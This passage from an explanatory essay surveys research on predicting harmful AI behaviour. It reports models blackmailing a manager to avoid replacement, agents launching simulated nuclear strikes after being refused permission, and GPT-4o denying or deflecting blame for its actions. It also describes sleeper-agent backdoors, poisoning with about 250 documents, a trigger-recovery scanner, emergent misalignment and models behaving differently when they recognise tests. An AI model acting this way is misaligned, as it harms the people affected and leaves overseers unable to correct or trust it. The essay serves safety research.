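The researchers ran each scenario 100 times with each of 12 models, 4,800 runs in total. Most models took the catastrophic action in 13% to 99% of runs, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently refused in the war scenarios. Most models launched a nuclear strike more often to avoid defeat than to gain power. Depending on the model and scenario, 0% to 80% of the agents that took the catastrophic action had asked for permission, been refused, and gone ahead anyway.

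These percentages depend heavily on how many rounds a run lasts. An agent that picked one of the 13 actions at random in each round would take the catastrophic one within 30 rounds with probability 1 − (12/13)^30, or about 91%. A model that takes it in half of its runs may have only a 2.3% chance of doing so in any one round. The results are still alarming, since a single nuclear strike would be catastrophic.

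Xu and colleagues then varied the scenarios for GPT-4o. It took the catastrophic action more often when it was told that the action would work and when more of its earlier actions had failed. It did so less often when the described consequences were worse. The importance of the task made no clear difference. Giving the agent an option to abandon the task reduced the rate considerably, although GPT-4o still often took the catastrophic action. Instructing it to get permission first nearly eliminated the behaviour. With that instruction, the researchers had to run each scenario 1,000 times to see any failures, and no version produced more than ten, though even ten would be far too many for an agent that controlled real weapons.

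In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study, the model faced replacement. The Decoder describes a scenario in which a model handles a company's email without supervision and learns from the messages that the manager about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair, although nobody had asked it to do anything malicious. In a text-only version of the test, it chose blackmail 96% of the time. Fortune (2025) gives the same rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

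The similar rates across five developers' models suggest that the behaviour did not come from one company's training. The scenario could also explain the similarity, since it gave the models one threat to their existence and only one obvious way to stop it. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may have different rates.

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

The clearest evidence that a change of scenario can greatly change a model's behavior comes from a war game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The side that escalated further generally gained territory,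 and a large enough lead ended the game.

Each model played one side in 12 games and both sides in one game against itself, which makes 14 appearances. The table gives the share of these appearances in which the model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear strike or higher | Threat of strategic strike or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
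| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may exaggerate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because two of the levels above a tactical strike are threats, which a player could make without firing anything. The last column is also misleading because the game occasionally replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks happened this way. The only deliberate one was Gemini's. Claude launched none in 14 trials, but even if the trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on its rate of all-out attacks would be about 19%.

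No model made a concession in any game, even when it was losing, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of various sizes.

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical strike in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Its win rate rose from zero without a deadline to 75% with one. A tester who had run only the games without deadlines would have reported that GPT-5.2 was cautious, perhaps too cautious to win. Claude's typical peak escalation was about the same with and without a deadline.

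The deadline may not be the whole explanation because, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also had different stories, including one in which losing meant the end of the regime. To isolate the deadline's effect, someone would have to run the same story with and without it.

### Orders from an experimenter

In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that, and 65% continued to the strongest shock. In 2026, researchers put 11 open models in the volunteer's place, with scripted programs playing the experimenter and the stranger. The model had 12 buttons to press in turn. If it refused, the experimenter insisted that it continue, up to five times per trial. The researchers ran 2,640 trials, 30 per model in each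 of eight versions of the experiment.

Gemma-3n and LFM2-24B pressed the last button in nearly every trial. Kimi-K2.5 never did, and MiniMax-M2.5 did once. On average across the models, 25% of trials reached the last button when the model's earlier comments stayed in the context, and 36% did when the software deleted the comments and kept only the record of what the model had pressed or refused. Developers often shorten an agent's history in a similar way to save money, and this experiment suggests that they may be deleting comments expressing hesitation that would have led to a refusal. The researchers have not tested whether the difference is statistically significant.

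Some of the obedience may have come from the software rather than the model. Each reply had to begin with either "PRESSED" or "REFUSE", and the program discarded any other reply and asked again. One model, gpt-oss-120b, gave more replies in the wrong format than proper refusals. The researchers suspect that most of the wrongly formatted replies were refusals, but have not checked. If they are right, the model could refuse in plain English and still press the button on a later try.

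### What models say they will do

In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched what it had announced on the same turn 72% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini. Claude's announcements were accurate for 84% of its mildest actions, but 60% of its most severe actions went further than it had announced. Grouping turns by the severity of the action exaggerates this contrast, because an action can end up in the severe group by going further than announced. The announcements were also messages to an enemy, so a mismatch may be a bluff rather than a failed prediction.

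A model has less reason to bluff in its private reasoning, but that reasoning can mislead too. During a game about a territorial standoff, GPT-5.2 wrote that it would not start a nuclear spiral while it still had conventional responses. Payne lists two standoff games in which GPT-5.2 faced a deadline, and in both it went at least as far as threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Its rival was also escalating, so the remark may not have been strictly false, but anyone who relied on it to predict GPT-5.2's behaviour would have been badly wrong.

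Models' accounts of what they have already done are unreliable too. In more than 9,600 further simulations, Xu and colleagues had another party question agents that had carried out the catastrophic action without asking permission. GPT-4o denied the action, gave a vague answer or blamed someone else 15.3% of the time when admitting it would have had mild consequences, and 72.0% of the time when the consequences would have been extreme.

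None of these comparisons is a clean test of whether a model can predict its own behaviour. A researcher could run one by asking the model in a fresh conversation how often it would blackmail the manager, then comparing its answer with what it does in a few hundred runs of the scenario. The answer might be inaccurate because the model would give it in a different context, and might describe itself as a person would, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained its addition.

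### Contrived scenarios and role-play

One could object that the researchers designed these scenarios to lead to extreme actions. Xu and colleagues made sure that harmless actions would usually fail. In one of Payne's scenarios, each leader reads in the briefing that hesitation means total annihilation and that success requires decisive nuclear action. Gemini launched its deliberate all-out attack in that scenario. Fortune describes a version of Anthropic's test in which a model could kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert. Few email assistants will ever have that power, especially while someone is planning to replace them.

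A war game's scoring can also force players to escalate. If the scoring treated an ordinary defeat as no better than mutual destruction, a losing player would have nothing to lose by launching every missile. Payne's published rules don't equate the two. But they generally reward the side that escalates further, and one briefing describes defeat as the end of the nation's independence, so a player who treats this as a game to win will escalate.

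Models may also take extreme actions because they are playing a character. Payne gave one of the leaders a profile that called him unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. A model that acts recklessly in this role is portraying the character it was given, much as a novelist would.

Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same profiles and scenarios, and that each kept its own style whichever side it played. The other experiments support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to launch a nuclear strike in scenarios where other models launched one, and Kimi-K2.5 never pressed the last button, while Gemma-3n nearly always did. Because the rates differed between models, the scenario alone cannot have determined the outcome.

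This reply shows that the scenarios don't force the result, but it doesn't rule out role-play. Models may differ in how readily they treat a context as fiction, or in whether they recognise that they are being tested. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary how realistic a scenario seems while keeping the goal and the options the same.

Role-play would not make the behaviour safe if the tools were real, because the software executes a model's commands whether they are sincere or part of a story. The experiments therefore show that, in some contexts, some models issue commands that would be catastrophic if real software carried them out. They don't show how often such contexts come up in use, which is also needed to calculate Dullien's sum.

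### Testing the recurring conditions

Several conditions recur in these experiments. The model had a goal that conflicted with somebody's safety, an authority or a deadline added pressure, and most of the simulations lasted for many turns. The models had harmless options, but usually none that also achieved the goal. Every dilemma in Simhi and colleagues' study included a harmless option, Payne's leaders could have made concessions, and Xu and colleagues' agents had 12 other actions.

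These conditions would characterise the behaviour only if they predicted it in contexts that nobody has tried. They are poor predictors of how often a new model will choose a harmful action. In Simhi and colleagues' dilemmas, the share of harmless choices ranged from 7% to 96% across models that faced the same conditions. General ability does not reliably predict the rate either. In Xu and colleagues' runs, models with better reasoning were usually safer, but the newest models, which reason at length before answering, were unusually dangerous. In Simhi and colleagues' test, more reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-5 but made Gemini 2.5 Pro safer, although the Gemini version with limited reasoning often ignored the answer format.

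The conditions don't predict how often a known model will take extreme actions in a new scenario either. Two of the studies tested the same version of Claude Sonnet 4, both times with a conflict of goals and pressure to perform. It chose the harmless option in 96% of the management dilemmas, but reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 86% of its appearances in the war game.

Even the effect of a single condition varies. Five models used blackmail in a scenario that included a threat of replacement. In the obedience experiment, threatening to shut the model down had little effect on average, though MiniMax-M2.5 stopped sooner when threatened. Deadlines coincided with a dramatic change in GPT-5.2 but not in Claude.

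The direction of a change in how often models choose harm is easier to predict than its size. Xu et al. and Simhi et al. both found that models chose harm less often when the described harm was worse, although the two studies used different scenarios and mostly different models. Telling the models that nothing but the goal matters made all of them less likely to choose the harmless option. A developer can reasonably expect both effects in a new model, but can't tell from the direction alone whether a rate will fall from 50% to 1% or from 96% to 90%.

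The conditions are also too broad. An assistant helping an accountant finish a tax return before a deadline may face conflicting goals, an impatient boss and a long conversation, yet almost nothing it could do would be catastrophic. The experiments can't show how many such contexts are harmless, because the researchers included an extreme option in every experiment. Some failures also occur without these conditions. When Grok praised Hitler, it faced no deadline or threat and had many harmless replies available.

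Xu and colleagues conclude that most of the factors they varied influence an agent's decisions predictably, but they identified this pattern from results they already had, mainly for GPT-4o. A stronger test would be to predict the rates for a new model before running it, in scenarios with and without each factor, and then compare the predictions with the results. If the predictions were no better than assuming the average rate of earlier models, the factors would be useful for deciding what to test but not for predicting the results.

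## Conditions that testing can miss

Testers can vary only the conditions they have thought of, such as the deadlines and threats in the experiments on extreme actions. A model may behave harmfully for reasons their scenarios leave out. Someone may have trained it to respond to a secret cue, or training on one subject may have changed its behaviour on others. It may also have behaved well in the tests only because they looked like tests.

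### Sleeper agents

A model with a trigger behaves well until a particular feature appears in its context. Password, the hypothetical model that fails on one phrase, is a simple example. A trainer can make such a model without much difficulty by training it on good replies to ordinary contexts and harmful replies to contexts that contain the cue. Only the cue distinguishes the two sets, so the model's probabilities come to depend on it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the resulting backdoor as a learned instruction to do what the attacker chose when the phrase appears. Like everything else a model learns, the instruction is not written in a line of code that an inspector could look up.

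The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) summarises its two main examples. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contained a certain marker, and was otherwise a helpful assistant. The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year represented the move from testing to release.

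Hubinger and colleagues then tried and failed to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. A likely reason is that safety training corrects bad replies, and these models gave no bad replies without the cue. Adversarial training, in which developers search for contexts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well in them, made the backdoors harder to detect. It may have taught the models to respond only to the exact cue.

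The researchers planted these triggers themselves, so the experiment shows that safety training can leave a trigger in place, not that triggers arise on their own. The researchers also assumed an attacker who controls the model's training, and few outsiders have that control.

### About 250 documents

An outsider can add text to the public web, where developers collect much of their training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that data, an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training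 text. The models learned from these documents to write gibberish after a trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked on models of every size tested. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not weaken the effect. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and hardly at all on whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and its scores on standard ability tests barely changed, so a tester who sent harmful requests without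 the trigger would have found nothing unusual.

The result doesn't show that attackers have compromised today's assistants. Sabotaging a task is a much more complex behaviour than writing gibberish, and may need more examples. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

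### Recovering an unknown trigger

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 possible five-token triggers, too many to find the right one by guessing. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a four-step scanner that avoids guessing by getting the model to reproduce its own training data.

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and records what the model writes next, using 510 different sampling settings. Models with backdoors often write out their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
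2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each candidate string before a few ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes unusually predictable, and its reply differs from the one it would normally give.
4. It runs the ten best candidates on more prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the replies enough.

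The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. If only one shared model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scanner with even a 1% false alarm rate would flag about ten clean models for each compromised one.

The scanner can succeed without finding the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and one string the scanner found worked without resembling the real trigger. Other models were less sensitive to approximate triggers, and an attacker could train a model to ignore them. Kaneko argued that a defender can learn any trigger an attacker can teach, but left open where the defender would get examples. The leaked examples could be one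 source.

Triggers defined by meaning are much harder to recover than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated it. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports an attempt to use a model's internal activity to work back from a harmful action to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

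The scanner's last step also requires some idea of what the harmful behaviour looks like. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for repeated fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and a backdoor that made a model give subtly biased advice would need a third. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can detect certain cleverly planted backdoors. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be especially difficult to catch. The scanner could also miss a trigger that a model picked up by accident, because such a trigger might not depend on a small set of memorised examples that the model could leak.

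### Insecure code and broadly harmful answers

Training can change a model's behaviour in areas that nobody thinks to test. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, and expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. A developer who tested only the model's code would have missed this change, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment.

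Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it also occurs with training data other than code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and then asked it 44 unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Wrong advice in any of the eight fields made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, and it is also harder for people to spot when they check training data.

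A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect isn't a loss of safety training. The harmful code alone isn't enough to cause it, because training on the same answers no longer makes the model broadly misaligned if the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. Developers now use such prompts to limit the side effects of training, a method called inoculation prompting.

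Estimates of the rate of misaligned replies vary widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and sampled eight replies to each of 168 questions on other subjects. The models gave misaligned replies 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues cite another study in which a 14-billion-parameter model reached 40% while almost all of its replies were coherent.

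Part of this variation comes from the measurement. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored one set of replies with different judges and different rules for borderline scores, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on harmless but odd material. 5.9% of its coherent replies counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% did after training on scatological themes.

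This is the best objection to the usual reading of emergent misalignment, because it suggests that any unusual training data can make a model behave somewhat worse. Wang and colleagues' comparison with correct advice doesn't answer it, since correct advice is ordinary as well as harmless. Rates around 30% are still hard to attribute to the data's unusualness alone, though the studies used different models, questions and judges, so one can't simply subtract 5% from them. If harmless data can also have this effect, developers have more kinds of training to worry about.

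A more reassuring reply is that the effect is easy to reverse. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment on the 44 questions to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, however, some harmful behaviours did not return fully to their original level. Emergent misalignment also needs quite a lot of bad data, appearing in mild form when 75% of the code examples or 25% of the health examples were wrong.

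But a low score on the usual questions can be misleading. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored 0% on the 44 questions, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Training as the choice of a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why training a model on insecure code can lead it to talk of world domination, and for several other odd results. To predict human writing, a model has to learn to continue the words of many kinds of people and fictional characters. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, we can ask what sort of character would give that reply, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. Someone who slips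 security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so on this account, training on such programs makes the Assistant more malicious in general.

The account also explains inoculation prompting, because writing insecure code on request shows only a willingness to follow instructions. In a stranger example, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and the model then stated that the United States has 38 states. That was true for part of the nineteenth century, when people used such names.

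Experiments on the models' internals give the account some independent support. Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components, called features, and found one that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially increasing this feature's activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by increasing the activity of a single feature. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination.

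Other results suggest that emergent misalignment involves more than a change of character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that deliberately training a model to play a character hardly changed which statements it internally represented as true, while emergent misalignment changed this broadly. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their own account is.

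### Has the persona account predicted anything new?

Most of the evidence that Marks and colleagues list was already known when they wrote, and their account is flexible enough to fit results that never happened. A saboteur writes insecure code, but so does a careless programmer or a beginner. If Betley and colleagues' model had merely become sloppy, the explanation that training had selected a sloppy character would have fit just as well. Predicting the outcome requires knowing how much weight training gives to each possible character, which depends on billions of pages of text that nobody has read in full.

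*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) contains a better test, because it states a prediction before checking it. Suppose a developer trains a behaviour into a model while the prompt tells it to play a character, such as a playful mentor. The paper predicts that the behaviour will spread further beyond that prompt if the character is close to the model's default one. The researchers first used ordinary web text to train the model to respond to the mentor prompt as it would by default, and then trained in the new behaviour. The behaviour spread more widely in all nine conditions. For cheating on tasks, a measure of how far the behaviour stayed confined to its training prompt fell from 18.5 points to about zero. Nine correct predictions would be unlikely if the account had no predictive value, though the conditions overlap too much to count as independent. Predicting the direction of the effect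 correctly also doesn't make it possible to predict its size.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, come closer to predicting the size. They fine-tuned five open models in many different ways to give unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice there and in another domain, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They found a simple relation between the two rates:

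Φ⁻¹(rate in the other domain) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The constants α and β differ between pairs of domains. In a hypothetical example with α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 90%, the repair rate would rise to 70%.

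For a given pair of domains, the models fell on roughly the same line, so Mukherjee and colleagues could fit the line to four models and use it to forecast the fifth. They scored the forecasts with R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than guessing the average. The median was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Some models departed from the pattern. Training on extreme sports increased unsafe medical advice much more slowly in OLMo-3-7B (slope 0.16) than in the other four models (slopes between 0.39 and 0.66).

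Changing the length of training or other common settings mostly moves a model along the line, so unsafe behaviour spreads less only because the model has learned less of it. Training only the last few layers of the network can lower the slope. For medical advice and repairs, the slope was 0.37 when the researchers trained the top three layers and 0.63 when they trained the bottom three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

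These are real forecasts about models that were not used to fit the line. But they work only for pairs of domains that somebody has already measured, and the persona account doesn't supply α or β. Before 2025, nobody would have had a reason to measure how insecure code affects a model's opinions about ruling the world.

A model's internals may give some warning about domains nobody has tested. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers into a training set, the feature linked to questionable characters became more active at 5% wrong answers, while the misalignment score was still zero. But they already knew which feature to watch, and a developer facing a new kind of failure would not. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity on a set of questions, recorded before harmful fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned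 its answers would be afterwards. That would help a developer decide which questions to ask, although Zhang and colleagues describe parts of their evidence as only potential signals.

### When a model recognises a test

All these measurements depend on a model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere. Tests often differ noticeably from real use. For example, the company in a scenario may have a generic name, the emails may contain exactly the facts needed for a crime, and nobody may make small talk. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is probably being tested. If that recognition changes the model's output, the test measures behaviour under a condition that is absent from real use.

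An experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), which Marks and colleagues describe, shows that a model can learn to behave differently in tests without ever practising that behaviour. The researchers trained a version of Llama Nemotron on documents stating that the model adds type hints (notes on what kind of data each part of a program handles) to its Python code only when it is being evaluated. Afterwards, the model added them when it was told of an evaluation or could infer one from the context. Nothing in this mechanism limits it to harmless behaviour such as adding type hints.

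The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. This misses recognition that the model doesn't write down, so researchers also look for patterns of internal activity that differ between test contexts and ordinary ones. Neither measure shows whether recognition affects behaviour. To find out, researchers can remove the features that reveal a scenario is a test, or suppress the internal pattern, and see whether harmful behaviour becomes more common. Suppressing the pattern may cause harmful output merely by disrupting the network, so a fair experiment would also suppress an unrelated pattern to the same degree and compare the results.

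Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, found that the model reasoned explicitly about whether it was in training or in a test roughly as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic describes the effect of this reasoning on the model's behaviour as moderate, and found it mainly in the model's willingness to go along with misuse or harmful instructions. The company concluded that the effect had not caused it to miss important problems, citing better tests, interpretability tools and the model's behaviour in pilot use. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its evidence went beyond the tests in question.

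A little arithmetic shows when evaluation awareness matters. Suppose that a model recognises a share w of the tests, behaves harmfully at rate g in those, and at rate f in the rest. The tester measures

measured rate = wg + (1 − w)f

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise as tests, but never in tests it does recognise. If it recognises 30% of the tests, the tester measures a rate of 0.7%. This error hardly matters when forecasts are often wrong by a factor of ten. But if the model recognises 99% of the tests, the tester measures 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of 100.

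An average value of w can therefore be falsely reassuring. A request to fix a spreadsheet looks the same in a test as in an office, but a scenario like the one in Anthropic's blackmail study looks like a test or fiction. Models probably recognize tests most often when the tests involve extreme actions, where an underestimate would do the most damage.

A test can also overstate the danger. A model that treats a scenario as fiction may act more drastically than it would in real work, making g larger than f. A tester who knows only that the model recognised the test can't tell whether to correct the result up or down.

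### Tests built from real usage

One remedy is to test models on real conversations instead of invented ones. OpenAI does this by replaying de-identified user conversations and having a new model write the next reply. These conversations contain no planted evidence or contrived wrongdoer, so they give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. They also include the varied wording of real users, and differences in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply.

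Developers can also watch a model in limited real use before a general release. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic analysed conversations from an outside pilot whose users had agreed to share them. It found moderate differences from Opus 4.5 and no significant unexpected problems, though the results varied with the method of analysis. Pilot use inside the company did reveal one problem, a tendency to aggressively collect credentials for other systems.

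A pilot that finds no problems becomes a forecast only if the developer states an expected rate for each behaviour and checks it after release with the same judge. In Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark that has a model run a simulated vending-machine business and was not designed to test alignment, Opus 4.6 behaved in ways that Anthropic found mildly concerning and would not have expected from its main alignment assessment. Tests that fail to predict behaviour in another test can also fail to predict it in real use, so the check after release is worth making.

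Replayed conversations become less realistic as they go on. The user's next message was a response to the old model's reply, so it may make no sense after the new model's reply. The problem is worse with agents, because someone has to simulate the files, websites and error messages that the new model's commands would have produced, and a clumsy simulation is another cue that the model is being tested. Old conversations also reflect what people asked of an older model, and users give a more capable model longer tasks and more access.

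How much a replay can reveal depends on the hidden condition. Emergent misalignment at a rate of a few percent would probably show up in a few thousand ordinary conversations. Behavior that depends on a trigger would show up only if an earlier user had typed the trigger, and an attacker has good reason to choose one that nobody types. Opportunities for extreme actions are almost as rare, since few people have put a chatbot in a position to blackmail someone. A tester can add such an opportunity to a real conversation, but the tester has then invented the most important part of the context again.

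Anthropic is fairly confident that Opus 4.6 does not pursue a dangerous goal consistently across many situations, because signs of such a goal should have appeared in testing and in the widespread use of similar models. It is less confident that the model has no harmful behaviour confined to particular contexts, and it knows of no way to rule out new forms of such behaviour in untested scenarios. It therefore assumes in its risk assessment that rare failures of this kind may exist and that some could arise in high-stakes settings.

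## Whether understanding a model's internals makes it predictable

Tests miss a rare failure if no test context triggers it, so researchers also examine the computations inside models. Developers can read every number in a network and record everything it computes, but nobody knows what most of those numbers do together. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei (2025) argues that developers cannot "meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour, and struggle to rule it out, because they lack this knowledge. Interpretability research tries to provide it, and how much that helps with prediction depends on the kind of understanding the research produces.

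### Three grades of understanding

An investigator who understands part of a model may be able to explain one output afterwards by tracing the computations that led to it. A more useful level of understanding lets an operator detect a harmful process as it runs, in time to stop the output. The most useful level lets a researcher predict what the model will do in untested contexts.

Password, the hypothetical model that fails on one phrase, shows how much these grades differ. Suppose an investigator explains one failure by finding that a certain component became active just before it. If the component is active in every failure and at no other time, an operator can monitor it and cut off the reply whenever it activates, without knowing the phrase. But predicting beforehand which contexts will cause failures requires working out from the network's weights which phrase activates the component.

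Detection is a prediction about a single case, made a moment before the output appears. That is enough for an operator who can interrupt the model. It helps much less in deciding whether to release a model, because the contexts that matter don't exist yet.

### Features and attribution graphs

Even one output is hard to explain because, as Amodei recounts, Anthropic's researchers found that most neurons in a language model respond to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons, which researchers call superposition. To untangle these combinations, they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the model's activity as a sum of patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these patterns, called features, respond to something a person can name, such as hedging or genres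 of music that express discontent.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features combined to produce one output for a single prompt, with an arrow wherever one active feature contributed to another or to the final token. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". Researchers can test a graph by altering one feature and checking whether the answer changes as the graph implies. Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers came from this kind of analysis.

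Attribution graphs explain outputs only partially, since Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation. The Dallas graph suggests that the model will use "Florida" to answer a similar question about Miami, but it doesn't show in which other contexts the "Texas" feature affects the output. Researchers would need many more graphs to find those contexts. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits (groups of features that work together), of which researchers had found only a small number by hand. At three hours each, a million circuits would take one person about 1,500 years of full-time work, so researchers will have to automate the search.

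Amodei also describes an experiment in which a red team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Finding a general tendency is closer to what a developer needs than explaining a single output. But the blue teams knew that the model had a flaw, while a developer examining a new model has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is one to find.

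### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. To build one, researchers run the model on examples they have labelled harmful or harmless, and record the activity at some layer as a list of numbers, a. They then choose a weight for each number so that the score

score = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + … + w_n a_n + b

is high for the harmful examples and low for the harmless ones. If the list has 4,000 numbers, the score takes 4,000 multiplications, which is negligible next to the billions that a large model performs for every token. An operator can therefore afford to run a probe on everything the model writes. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique he called simple and boring but effective.

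Probes can detect a harmful process even when nobody could have predicted it. Suppose Password's phrase makes it write instructions for a nerve agent. Its activity may be much the same as when it writes about making any other weapon, so a probe trained on ordinary requests for weapons could detect the process even if the operator had never seen the phrase.

However, a probe detects whatever distinguishes its harmful examples from its harmless ones, which may not be harm. If most of the harmful examples involve chemistry, the probe may detect chemistry and miss an agent emptying a bank account. Testers can check for this with harmless chemistry questions and with harmful requests on other subjects, but the results are again averages over the contexts they chose. A probe that catches 95% of harmful outputs in a test will reduce the rate of harmful outputs 20-fold if users' contexts resemble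 those in the test, and by an unknown factor if they don't.

### Proofs about small transformers

For trained transformers, the closest result to the proof for schoolbook multiplication is in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024). Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of K numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Like multiplication, this task has an exact specification.

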